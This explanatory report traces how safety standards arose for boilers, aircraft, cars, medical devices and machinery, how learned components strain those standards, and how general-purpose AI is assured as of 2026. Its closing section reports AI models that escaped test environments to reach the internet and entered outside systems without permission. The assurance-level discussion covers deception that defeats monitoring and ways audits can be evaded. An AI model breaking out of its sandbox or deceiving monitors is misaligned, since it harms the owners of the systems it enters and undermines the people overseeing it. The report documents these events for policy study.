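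Selection bias can make accidents seem more likely to lead to standards than they are. Suppose that 100 serious accidents happen with new technologies and 5 of them lead to standards. (These numbers are invented, and the true share could be much higher or lower.) A historian who starts from the 5 standards will find an accident behind each one and may conclude that accidents produce standards, even though the other 95 led to none. Measuring the true share would require starting from a list of accidents and following each one for about twenty years.

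Accidents that did not lead to standards are hard to find because historians of standards have no reason to mention them, though a few appear in passing. In 1937 the head of the FDA reminded the public of dinitrophenol, a drug that had gone on sale some years earlier and was still killing and blinding people. Those deaths had not led to a law, and few accounts of drug regulation would mention them if sulfanilamide syrup had not poisoned people that year. In 2010 Congress held hearings on unintended acceleration in Toyota cars, but the US regulator never required carmakers to follow a standard for electronics.

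Boilers, aircraft, industrial controls, medical devices and cars are a biased sample because all five ended up with mature standards. Two of them developed standards without a disaster, so a disaster isn't necessary. But the sample can't show that a disaster is enough, because it includes no technologies that failed to develop mature standards.

### What else produces a standard

The avionics standard grew mainly out of disputes between applicants and certifiers. A company that does not know what evidence officials will accept may prepare too much and waste money, or prepare too little and find out only when the aircraft is nearly finished. Officials lose time too, and they look arbitrary when two offices demand different things. These problems arise on every project, while crashes are rare, so the pressure for a clearer text is steady, and it comes from people who know exactly which sentences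 are unclear. DO-178B replaced DO-178A largely because of this pressure.

Large buyers want a standard because it saves work. If 10 carmakers buy from the same 100 suppliers and each sets its own safety requirements, the industry has 1,000 separate arrangements to negotiate and check. With a shared standard, 110 companies learn one document and each contract can refer to it. MISRA's C coding rules for cars began this way. Buyers can also enforce a standard without the law, by refusing to buy from suppliers that do not meet it. However, they care only about their own costs, and may accept evidence that would not satisfy a passenger.

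Insurers pay for accidents, so they have a reason to ask for evidence of safety beforehand and to charge more without it. The Hartford company did this for boilers, and the rest of the trade adopted its specifications. Brundage and colleagues describe something similar for consumer products in Europe, where retailers want proof that a product conforms to the rules and insurers use that proof to set prices. But insurers have to be able to estimate the risk. Airlines in 1925 could not get liability cover, which is one reason they wanted the government to set standards first. Brundage and colleagues add that it has often taken a legal mandate to get every company to take part in voluntary testing.

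Liability works through fear of lawsuits, and it did little for steamboat safety because hardly anyone sued. It tends to spread existing standards more than create new ones, because a judge or jury needs something to compare the manufacturer's conduct with.

Insurance and lawsuits both depend on accidents, but these are ordinary accidents, most of which never reach a newspaper. A boiler insurer with 170 explosions a year to study did not need a famous one. Similarly, the FDA's recall figures and the 34 incidents that Britain's HSE analysed shaped what regulators asked for, though most of the cases were small.

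Cross-border trade can produce a standard even when nobody is pressing for more safety. European law on medical devices is the clearest case. In 1975 and 1976 the FDA recalled models of a pacemaker made by the American company Medtronic, because moisture was getting in and batteries were running down. Alan Howard, then Medtronic's new legal director in Europe, told Fraser and colleagues in an interview that he visited health ministries in several countries and found that most did not know what a device recall was. He and a colleague then persuaded other manufacturers to form an association in 1978, which later proposed rules to the European Commission.

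Faulty pacemakers gave the companies a reason to start talking, but the Commission acted for commercial reasons. Between 1988 and 1990 it received notice of 25 sets of draft national rules on devices. A company would have had to satisfy each set separately, so the Commission concluded that common rules were essential to remove barriers to trade. The first directive, on powered implants such as pacemakers, followed in 1990. Under it, a manufacturer with one certificate could sell throughout the Community. The European Union later decided that the directives, which manufacturers had influenced, had required too little clinical evidence, and it replaced them in 2017.

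The pacemaker manufacturers also had a model to copy. At their first meeting with Commission officials, who had no expertise in medical devices, they explained the American law of 1976. Such borrowing affects how long a standard takes more than it affects whether anyone wants one. IEC 61508 took fifteen years. Carmakers adopted its central concepts and went from an outline to ISO 26262 in about seven years. The medical device committee started from an American standard and published IEC 62304 five years after the original. But ISO 26262 and IEC 62304 also kept the assumptions of the standards they borrowed from, including that engineers can write down in advance what the software is supposed to do.

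## Machine learning in the same four industries, 2010s to 2026

The software standards of all four industries assume that engineers can write down in advance what a program should do. Machine learning does not fit this assumption. Developers give a program many examples, such as photographs labelled "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", and a training procedure adjusts numbers inside the program until its answers mostly match the labels. All four industries therefore had to decide again what counts as evidence that software is safe, though this time each already had a regulator and a mature software standard.

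### Why learned components do not fit the older standards

A learned component is one whose behaviour comes from training. Most are neural networks, which multiply their inputs by numbers called weights, add up the results, and repeat this through several layers.

Engineers use machine learning for tasks they cannot specify completely, such as recognising pedestrians in every combination of clothing, posture and light. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the intended behaviour comes from the training data instead of written requirements. A reviewer can trace a line of ordinary avionics code to the requirement it serves, but cannot usefully do the same for one weight among millions in a trained model.

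Flawed training data can also make a network fail, even if its code is correct. If nearly all the training photographs of pedestrians were taken in daylight, the network may miss pedestrians at night. Checking a network once and reusing it doesn't solve this. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, point out that developers often take a general-purpose network and train it further for a particular task. The further training changes the weights, so earlier evidence about the network no longer applies.

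Code coverage, one of the main measures in DO-178C, says little about a neural network. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage, because every input passes through the whole network. The aircraft alarm that needed four tests as an ordinary program illustrates the problem. It should sound if the aircraft is low and either the wheels or the flaps are up. A very small network could do this by calculating a score:

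2 × (low) + 1 × (wheels up) + 1 × (flaps up)

Each term in brackets is 1 if true and 0 if false, and the alarm sounds when the score is above 2.5. Suppose poor training data produced a weight of 1.4 instead of 2. The alarm would not sound when the aircraft was low with only the wheels up, because the score would be 2.4. The code is the same with either weight. A test with the aircraft high and both wheels and flaps up runs the entire calculation, so it gives the same coverage for both versions, and both produce the right answer.

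Aviation's standards bodies reached a similar conclusion. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a review of existing standards, found that traditional methods could not provide enough confidence on their own. The FAA, the US regulator, also states on its machine learning page, *Technical Discipline*, that the safety of such systems cannot rely on traditional design assurance.

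### Medical devices: approval by trial

Machine learning entered medicine in the 1990s. In 1995 the FDA approved PAPNET, which used neural networks to pick out suspicious cells on cervical smear slides for a person to recheck. Other products that marked suspicious areas on medical images followed. In 2012 the FDA issued guidance asking manufacturers of such software for radiology to measure its accuracy and, where necessary, how well doctors read images with its help. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, reached the market later. The FDA cleared an early example, a heart-imaging program from the company Arterys, in January 2017.

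In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It was the first authorised device to give a screening result without a doctor interpreting the image. In a trial at primary care clinics, the device flagged 173 of the 198 patients who had more than mild disease (87 per cent) and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (90 per cent).

The trial let the FDA judge the device without a specification of what a diseased retina looks like. The FDA needed several hundred patients, photographs, and expert diagnoses to compare with the device's answers. This works because an error rate of around one in ten is tolerable in a screening test, since patients repeat the test and it finds many cases that would otherwise be missed. No trial could show that an aircraft system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

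A trial also tests only one version of a network. Manufacturers want to retrain their networks as they collect more data, but each significant change could require a new application to the FDA. The agency therefore introduced the "predetermined change control plan", in which a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they could introduce. If the FDA accepts the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Most software recalls in the 1990s resulted from changes made after release. As a safeguard, the plan commits the manufacturer to a test procedure before the new version exists.

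The FDA issued its guidance on these plans on 4 December 2024. *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) calls that version initial and a version of 18 August 2025 final. But *FDA Guidances on AI-Enabled Devices* (Nichols, 2025) already described the guidance as final in July, so 2024 is the better date for the final guidance.

In January 2025 the FDA also published draft guidance on the whole life of an AI-enabled device. The agency says the draft recommends what to include in an application and how to design, develop, deploy and maintain the device. By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 such devices. An FDA agenda lists the final version on its B-list, which is for guidance the agency will publish if it has the resources.

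Medicine has no mature standard for learned components, because the FDA's documents are recommendations from one country's regulator and the revision of IEC 62304 is still unfinished.

### Cars: sale before guidance

Tesla switched on its Autopilot steering in October 2015, using cameras and neural networks to recognise lanes and vehicles. Simpler camera-based warnings were on sale by about 2008, so a stricter count could start then. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so Tesla did not need a regulator's approval or an agreed method of assurance.

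ISO 26262 was of limited help because it deals with malfunctions, and software can misjudge the images from a working camera. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. US accident investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. No part had broken, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded her earlier movements, which it needed to predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

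Carmakers call protection against this kind of accident "safety of the intended functionality". ISO published a provisional specification on it in 2019 and the full standard, ISO 21448, in 2022. Engineers classify driving situations as known or unknown, and as safe or hazardous. They then change the design to make the known hazardous situations safe, and test widely to find the unknown ones. The testing is the weaker part, because engineers can't tell how many unknown situations remain.

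UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles, came out in April 2020. Philip Koopman, who had testified against Toyota in the Bookout trial, led much of the drafting. The standard requires the developer to write a safety case and lists topics the case must address, including training data. It does not set a minimum for the vehicle's performance, so much depends on the independent assessor.

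In November 2024, Ullrich and colleagues judged that the assurance needed for AI in safety-critical systems was still not in place. They thought that car standards covered data and the whole life cycle less thoroughly than general AI standards did, and that the general standards were themselves unfinished. ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, appeared the following month and covers both data and the life cycle. But it is a publicly available specification (PAS), a provisional document that ISO must later turn into a standard or withdraw, so cars had guidance on machine learning in 2024 but not yet a mature standard.

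International law developed at about the same pace. UN Regulation 157, adopted in June 2020 and in force from January 2021, allows a car to steer and brake by itself without the driver watching the road. At first it applied only up to 60 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The car must detect when those conditions are ending, signal the driver to take over, and stop if the driver does not respond. An amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023. A UN regulation on driver assistance followed in 2024, nine years after Autopilot's release. A regulation on automated driving in general was due for a vote in June 2026.

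The United States has not adopted these regulations. Waymo, an American company, began charging for rides in automated cars in Arizona in December 2018, two years before Regulation 157 came into force. At first, most of the cars had a safety driver.

### Aviation: guidance before use

*A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry* (Barr and Imroz, 2025) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set up a task force on AI in October 2018 and published a roadmap in February 2020. EASA's first usable guidance, which covered machine learning that assists people, followed in December 2021, when no cockpit product based on machine learning had been approved. *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* (Warwick) later reported only that the Swiss company Daedalean hoped to have a camera system for spotting other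 aircraft certified by early 2025.

In March 2024, the second issue of EASA's guidance, which the agency calls a concept paper, added systems that act under human supervision. EASA proposed a third issue on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA, it adds reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and systems that operate with little or no human intervention. The original roadmap scheduled guidance on such autonomous systems for 2028, so EASA is about two years ahead of its plan.

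EASA proposed its first rules on AI on 10 November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act (EASA, 2026). The comment period closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal, applying the general rules to particular areas of aviation, was still to come.

The FAA, by contrast, prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. It began formal discussions with companies in about 2022 and issued its own roadmap in 2024. Bezzecchi et al. describe its first agreement, with their colleagues at Collins Aerospace. Collins had a program that suggests the best cruising altitude to the pilot, and replaced its heavy calculations with a small neural network. The software is Level D, the lowest level that requires evidence, because the pilot can reject a bad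 suggestion. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its training data and its test results, and the two agreed on a way to show compliance. The FAA made no concession for the network being a small part of a larger system.

Both agencies want a shared standard, and a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been writing one since 2019. It will be called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In mid-2025, a EUROCAE page gave 31 December 2025 as the target for finishing it. That August, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, reported that the first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and gave a new target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed ED-324 as a draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026. Explanatory material and worked examples are due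 in mid-2027.

The first edition will also be limited to networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and to software up to Level C. The committee has not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B, which cover failures that could kill people. EASA is excluding those two levels for now too.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA also objects that the draft contains too much on how to develop a network and too little on how to evaluate the finished one. The FAA would rather have applicants state how accurate the network must be, how much error to expect, how strongly its output reacts to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the permitted inputs, then provide evidence for each. DO-178B graded the process because nobody could measure the failure rate of critical software. A network's errors on sample data are much easier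 to measure, so the FAA has a good case at lower assurance levels, where tests can verify the required rates.

### Limit the conditions, justify the data, monitor the result

Despite their differences, EASA and the FAA broadly agree on a method, and versions of it appear in the car standards too. The applicant limits the conditions under which the component may operate, shows that the training data represent those conditions, and watches for departures from them in service. Ordinary development is usually drawn as a V, going down from requirements to code and up again through testing. EASA draws the machine learning process as a W, and describes how a 2020 project with the company Daedalean added the second V for data and training.

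Consider, as a hypothetical example, an airport-sign reader, which researchers have used as a test case. A camera on the aircraft reads the signs beside runways and taxiways so that the pilots know which runway or taxiway they are approaching. All the numbers that follow are invented.

The developer first defines the "operational design domain", the set of conditions in which the component is allowed to operate. For the sign reader, the domain might cover three kinds of light, four kinds of weather, five ranges of distance and ten types of sign, which make 600 combinations. Outside these conditions, the system must switch itself off or warn the crew.

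The developer then checks the data against that list. With 50 photographs of each combination, the collection would contain 30,000. If 30 of the combinations have no photographs, perhaps because nobody took any in snow at dusk, the developer has to either collect them or remove those conditions from the permitted domain. High average accuracy is not enough, because it could hide complete failure in those 30 combinations. The developer also has to check the labels, since a network trained on wrongly labelled signs will learn the mistakes.

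The developer must keep some photographs out of training to test the finished network on images it has never seen. If the network reads 3,000 test images without an error, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This assumes that the images are independent and resemble those the aircraft will encounter. Three thousand frames from one video of one taxiway would provide very little evidence, because neighbouring frames are almost identical.

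Besides test results, EASA asks the applicant to put a limit on how much worse the network could perform on new inputs than on the training data, and to show that small disturbances, such as dirt on the lens, do not change the answer. The first is hard because the mathematical limits available are usually too loose for large networks, as EASA itself acknowledges, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). An EASA research project that ended in 2024 looked for practical ways to do both and to judge whether data are representative.

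After training, the developer freezes the network and moves it to the aircraft's computer, which is usually slower and may store the weights less precisely. The developer has to show that the move has not changed the network's behaviour.

Monitoring begins when the component enters service. One technique, which Ullrich and colleagues call out-of-distribution detection, compares each new input with the training data and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. The system can then fall back on something simpler or hand over to a person. The operator also records data so that engineers can see whether performance is declining, for example because airports have changed their signs.

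The method's main weakness is that people write the list of conditions and may leave out something that matters. The sign reader's list has no entry for a sign half covered by a parked vehicle. The network could misread a photograph of one even when the light, weather and distance are within the permitted limits, and the monitor might not detect the problem. A human fallback is not always a safeguard either. EASA warned in its 2026 paper that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, because people may trust a system too much or too little.

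The method also becomes much harder to use at higher levels. Level C allows about one failure per 100,000 flight hours. Engineers could support that rate at 95 per cent confidence with 300,000 hours free of serious errors, about what 100 busy aircraft fly in a year. Level A would need three billion hours. The committee says it stopped at Level C because machine learning is new, but the hours needed at higher levels would also be a good reason.

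### Safety nets and the levels reached so far

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, studied a way to avoid statistical evidence altogether. Their example is ACAS X, the newest version of a system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Engineers calculate a table in advance that contains a score for every possible instruction, given each combination of positions, speeds and earlier advice. The system gives the instruction with the highest score. The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, and even a heavily reduced one takes up about 4, while a current flight computer may have half a gigabyte.

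A neural network can learn the table and store it in far less space, but it gets some entries wrong. A safety net corrects them in four steps:

- Train the network on every entry in the table.
- Run the network on every entry and note each one where its advice differs from the table's.
- Store the correct advice for those entries in a small second table.
- In flight, look in the second table first, and use the network only if the situation is not there.

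The combined system then matches the original table at every entry. A large enough second table can make even a poor network safe, though a better network needs a smaller one.

The researchers tried this on two simplified open-source systems. The results show how few corrections a good network needs.

| | Turning advice | Climb and descent advice |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries checked | about 2.2 million | about 36.5 million |
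| Entries the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Entries needing correction | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Total size | 4.8 megabytes | 223 megabytes |

Both fit in a current flight computer and produced a result in less than a ten-thousandth of a second on a desktop computer. The real system has one second to do this.

Christensen and colleagues state the limits of the guarantee clearly. It holds only at the points in the table. Real aircraft are nearly always between points, where the system uses the nearest one, whereas the original ACAS X blends the scores of the surrounding points. In the turning system, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. The real vertical system would have about 32 times as many entries per network. At the same error rate and in the same storage format, its second table would be about 7 gigabytes, larger than the reduced table it was meant to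 replace. The researchers propose a more compact format of around 420 megabytes, which would barely fit.

A more basic limit is that the method works only if somebody already knows the right answer for every input. The table is a complete specification, and the network compresses it. Having a complete specification removes most of the reasons learned components don't fit DO-178C, but requiring one excludes most of the tasks for which engineers want machine learning. For example, nobody has a table of every possible photograph of a taxiway sign. The Collins altitude program is similar, since its network replaced an existing calculation that could supply the right answers.

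Learned components have so far reached Level D in an agreement with a regulator and Level C in research. For Level C, Christensen and colleagues cite work on reading runway signs, in which developers used a specially designed training process to help meet the conventional objectives. *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II*, a talk on such a process, explains that it was needed because regulators recognised no standard method, even for low-criticality systems. A related paper co-written by Holzapfel considers versions of the sign reader up to Level B, mainly to show what goes wrong under the current standards.

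Nobody has published an approved route to Level B or A. Existing collision avoidance systems generally need Level B software, so even a perfect safety net would fall outside the first edition of ED-324. FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a research report published in July 2026, concerns a learned system at Level A, the highest level.

### Industrial machinery: kept out of safety functions

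Suppliers were promoting neural computers to chemical companies by about 1991, and manufacturers have since used machine learning to inspect products and predict breakdowns. They have mostly kept it out of the functions that protect people, much as an earlier generation kept ordinary programs out of emergency shutdown systems. IEC 61508 encouraged this by advising, from its first edition, against using AI to correct faults in any safety function above SIL 1, the lowest integrity level.

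ISO/IEC TR 5469, the first international document on the subject, came out in January 2024. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can assure the first class with existing safety standards and the second with additional methods, but no known method is enough for the third. A developer might put a small network with a few inputs in the second class and a large image recogniser in the third. The developer could then add a conventional safeguard to limit what the recogniser may do. For example, if a camera is supposed to stop a robot when a person approaches, a pressure mat could also stop it independently.

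TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains information but no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply requirements, but as a technical specification, a type of document ISO and the IEC use when a subject is still developing or experts do not yet agree enough for a full standard. Machinery will therefore lack a mature standard for learned components even after TS 22440 is published.

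The EU Machinery Regulation of 2023 will apply first, from 20 January 2027. A manufacturer that uses machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" for a safety function will need an outside body to assess it before sale. The assessors will have no agreed list of evidence to work from, just as the FDA's reviewers had none for the Therac-25 in 1986. Unlike those reviewers, they will see the product before anyone uses it.

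### First and second delays compared

The table compares each industry's wait for guidance on learned components with its original wait for guidance on software. None of the four has a mature standard for learned components, so the last column shows how long software standards took to mature, for comparison only.

| Industry | Learned components first sold | First guidance on them | Delay | Original delay to first guidance | Original delay to maturity |
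|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | After the guidance | 2021 | None | 4 years | 14 years |
| Industrial control | About 1991, outside safety functions | 2024 | 33 years | 12 years | 31 years |
| Medical devices | 1995 | 2012 | 17 years | 19 years | 34 years |
| Cars | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years | 17 years | 34 years |

Several of these dates are debatable. If deep learning counts as a new technology, the delay in medicine is 4 years instead of 17, running from 2017 to 2021, when the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published ten short principles for machine learning in devices. The figure for cars counts the first specification on intended functionality as the first guidance, although it was not only about machine learning. If ISO/PAS 8800 is counted as the first guidance instead, the delay is 9 years. The industrial figure of 33 years is misleading because hardly anyone's safety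 depended on a learned component during that period.

Cars show the clearest improvement, with the second delay much shorter than the first whichever date is used. Carmakers had ISO 26262 to build on and a committee that already met regularly. Public attention probably also helped, since crashes of automated cars made the news worldwide.

Aviation's result looks best partly because of how the delay is measured. If nobody may use a technology until guidance exists, the delay counted from first commercial use is zero. Aviation does less well when the count begins with the start of committee work. RTCA's committee took about 20 months to produce the first DO-178, while the committee for ED-324 has worked for about seven years without publishing it. The comparison is a little unfair, because DO-178 had no specific objectives and ED-324 will have many. DO-178B is closer to ED-324 in detail, and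 it came out more than twelve years after the first committee met. Still, even an experienced industry whose regulator started early has not written a machine learning standard quickly.

In aviation, regulators both shortened the delay and held back deployment until guidance existed. EASA produced guidance before any manufacturer had a cockpit product to sell, and is unlikely to have done so if approving such products had not been its job. It will not yet consider learned components at Levels A and B. While that restriction lasts, passengers miss the reduction in existing risks that EASA accepts some AI applications would bring.

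Automated driving allows a comparison between countries that approve vehicles before sale and the United States, where federal law requires no such approval. Countries that require approval generally did not let drivers stop watching the road until a UN regulation set the conditions. By then, companies in the United States were already carrying passengers in automated vehicles. The comparison is rough because American states had their own rules and the best-funded developers were American.

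Medicine is an exception among industries that require approval before sale, because its regulator did not wait for a standard. The FDA must clear or approve most medical devices that use machine learning, and it authorised more than 1,000 of them before it had final guidance on their life cycle. It could do this because a trial with several hundred patients can measure whether a screening device works. A regulator that can test the result directly has less need of an agreed method for judging the development process. Aviation and industrial regulators rarely have that option, because the failures they care about are too rare to appear in any practical test.

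None of this shows that standards will mature sooner the second time. Cars would match their original 34 years only in 2049, so their standards could still mature faster than before. Medicine, counted from PAPNET, reaches 34 years in 2029, the earliest year the revised IEC 62304 is likely to appear.

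## Assurance of general-purpose AI, 2020 to December 2026

The older software standards all start from a known function whose dangers an engineer can list, but a general-purpose AI model has no such function. Large language models, the best-known kind, learn from a large body of text to predict what comes next, and can draft a contract, write software or answer a medical question. A wrong answer is harmless in a quiz but could kill someone in a clinic, so a developer who doesn't know where people will use the model can't easily grade it by the harm it could do. The developer can't narrow the operating conditions much either, because customers buy the model for its many uses.

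Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have published many documents about general-purpose AI models since 2023, but none of these was a mature standard by December 2026.

### Three possible starting dates

OpenAI began selling access to its language model GPT-3 in 2020. Most customers were software developers who built it into writing tools and similar products. This was the first commercial use, which is also the starting point for the older industries.

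OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and analysts estimated that it had 100 million users about two months later. Counting from that release measures how long the general public has used general-purpose AI without a safety assurance standard.

Agents became common products in 2025 and 2026. An agent is a model that acts over many steps with little supervision, for example by running programs or changing files. It can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's mistake usually does harm only if a person acts on it. Measuring the delay in standards from the arrival of agents is therefore like measuring the avionics standard's delay from the A320, when computers took over an airliner's primary controls. That starting date is probably too late, because people had already followed bad advice from chatbots.

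| End of the delay | From GPT-3, 2020 | From ChatGPT, 2022 | From agents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, 2023 | 3 years | 1 year | −2 years |
| NIST profile for generative AI, 2024 | 4 years | 2 years | −1 year |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | 5 years | 3 years | 0 years |
| No mature standard by December 2026 | 6 years so far | 4 years so far | 1 year so far |

The 2024 profile is the best candidate for first guidance because the 2023 framework covers all kinds of AI. First guidance therefore took about 4 years, as it did for avionics software.

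### Management, disclosure or evidence of safety

A document about AI safety can govern how a company manages risk, what it discloses, or what evidence it needs to show that a model is safe. An assurance standard has to cover that evidence.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | What it mainly governs |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, 2023 | Voluntary | Management |
| ISO/IEC 42001, 2023 | Voluntary, with outside certification | Management |
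| Company safety frameworks, from 2023 | Each company's own rules | Evidence, on terms the company sets |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Voluntary way to meet a legal duty | Management, disclosure to the regulator and some evidence |
| European harmonised standards | Late; first due in 2025 | Evidence and management for high-risk uses |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure |
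| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Disclosure |

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. An organisation that follows it assigns responsibility for AI risks, works out where a system will be used and what could go wrong, measures the risks and acts on them. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. The framework's 2024 profile lists 12 risks of generative AI and suggests about 200 actions.

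ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how a company manages AI. An outside certifier checks that the company has an AI policy, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects problems. The certificate covers these procedures, not the safety of any model. A company could in principle judge its chatbot's rate of wrong drug doses acceptable, record that decision properly and keep its certificate.

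Company safety frameworks deal more directly with evidence that a model is safe. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, published the first prominent one in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own. Under these frameworks, a developer names dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone with basic training make a biological weapon, and tests each new model for them. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer must add stronger safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to a model for the first time because it could no longer rule out that the model had passed the threshold for biological weapons.

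These frameworks resemble integrity levels in that both require more protection as the danger increases. But each company writes its own thresholds, judges its own results and can change the rules. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company, under certain conditions, to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, whereas aircraft makers have no such option under DO-178C.

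The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, puts much of this into a shared text. Developers can use it to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, which began to apply to general-purpose models that August. Its safety chapter covers only the most capable models. Their developers have to write a safety framework, test for severe risks, report the results to the EU's AI Office and notify it of serious incidents. They also need independent outside evaluators, unless they can't find qualified ones or the model is about as safe as one already assessed. The code is the closest document in the table to an assurance standard, but developers still set their own acceptable level of risk.

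The European harmonised standards are a separate project, and a company that follows one gets a legal presumption that it complies with the law. In 2023 the Commission asked for standards on AI by April 2025, but the committees missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses, partly because the standards were not ready. At the time, the standards bodies were aiming to finish by the end of 2026. The standards mainly cover particular uses, such as software that screens job applicants, so even if they were finished, they would leave most of the problem of assuring general-purpose models unsolved.

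California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill that would have required annual outside audits. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new model, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. They can be fined for breaking their own framework, but the law sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer can comply by following weak rules of its own. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. News From The States reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that by October 2026 California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory audits, though lawmakers were still learning what evaluators do.

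### The four AI Assurance Levels

If audits become mandatory, someone will have to decide how thorough they must be. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026. At higher levels, the auditor sees more, relies less on what the company says, and can be more confident in the conclusion.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
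|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of one system through an interface, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Abilities that only skilled prompting reveals; practice that differs from the documents; any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| 2, moderate | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; safety cases; staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
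| 3, high | All models, training data and relevant decisions, monitored over several years | Very sophisticated deception that also corrupts the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
| 4, very high | Everything in level 3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

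Brundage and colleagues say the costs are very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 4 is strict enough that the United States and China might use it to check each other's compliance with an agreement.

Suppose a company has run 1,000 internal safety tests, 10 of them faulty, and a level 2 auditor repeats 50 chosen at random. The auditor has about a 40 per cent chance of picking at least one faulty test. Repeating 200 tests raises the chance to about 89 per cent. But sampling from the list can't find a model that the company left off it. Level 3 addresses this by accounting for how the company used its computing power, since a large secret training run would leave a gap in the records.

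Much of the proposal is about audits that are correct about one thing and misleading about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor tests the public chatbot, while employees use a more capable internal version with fewer restrictions.
- The company gives the model a new tool or loosens a filter after the audit.
- Each part of the system is safe alone, but an agent combines several harmless steps into a harmful one.
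- The public product is secure, but a thief can copy the model from the company's servers and run it without safeguards.

They therefore want auditors to examine whole companies, including how those companies make decisions, and conclusions to lapse when their assumptions stop being true. The older standards handle change more simply, by requiring the developer to recheck the affected parts, but this is much harder with a product whose settings may change every week.

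An AI Assurance Level records how thoroughly the auditor investigated, unlike the similar-looking integrity levels in DO-178B and IEC 61508, which set how much evidence the developer must produce. Brundage and colleagues leave open which level each kind of system needs, and say that safety cases for whole companies still need research. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would benefit from more demand for audits.

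### The White House accord

In the summer of 2026, AI agents were breaking into other companies' computers. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered outside systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their tests. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the Trump administration faced growing scrutiny over such risks.

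On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. (Later official statements list SpaceX, another Musk company, instead of xAI.) As Mascellino describes it, each company should set up four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use
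- an internal team that checks that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure that problems are fixed

The accord created no legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

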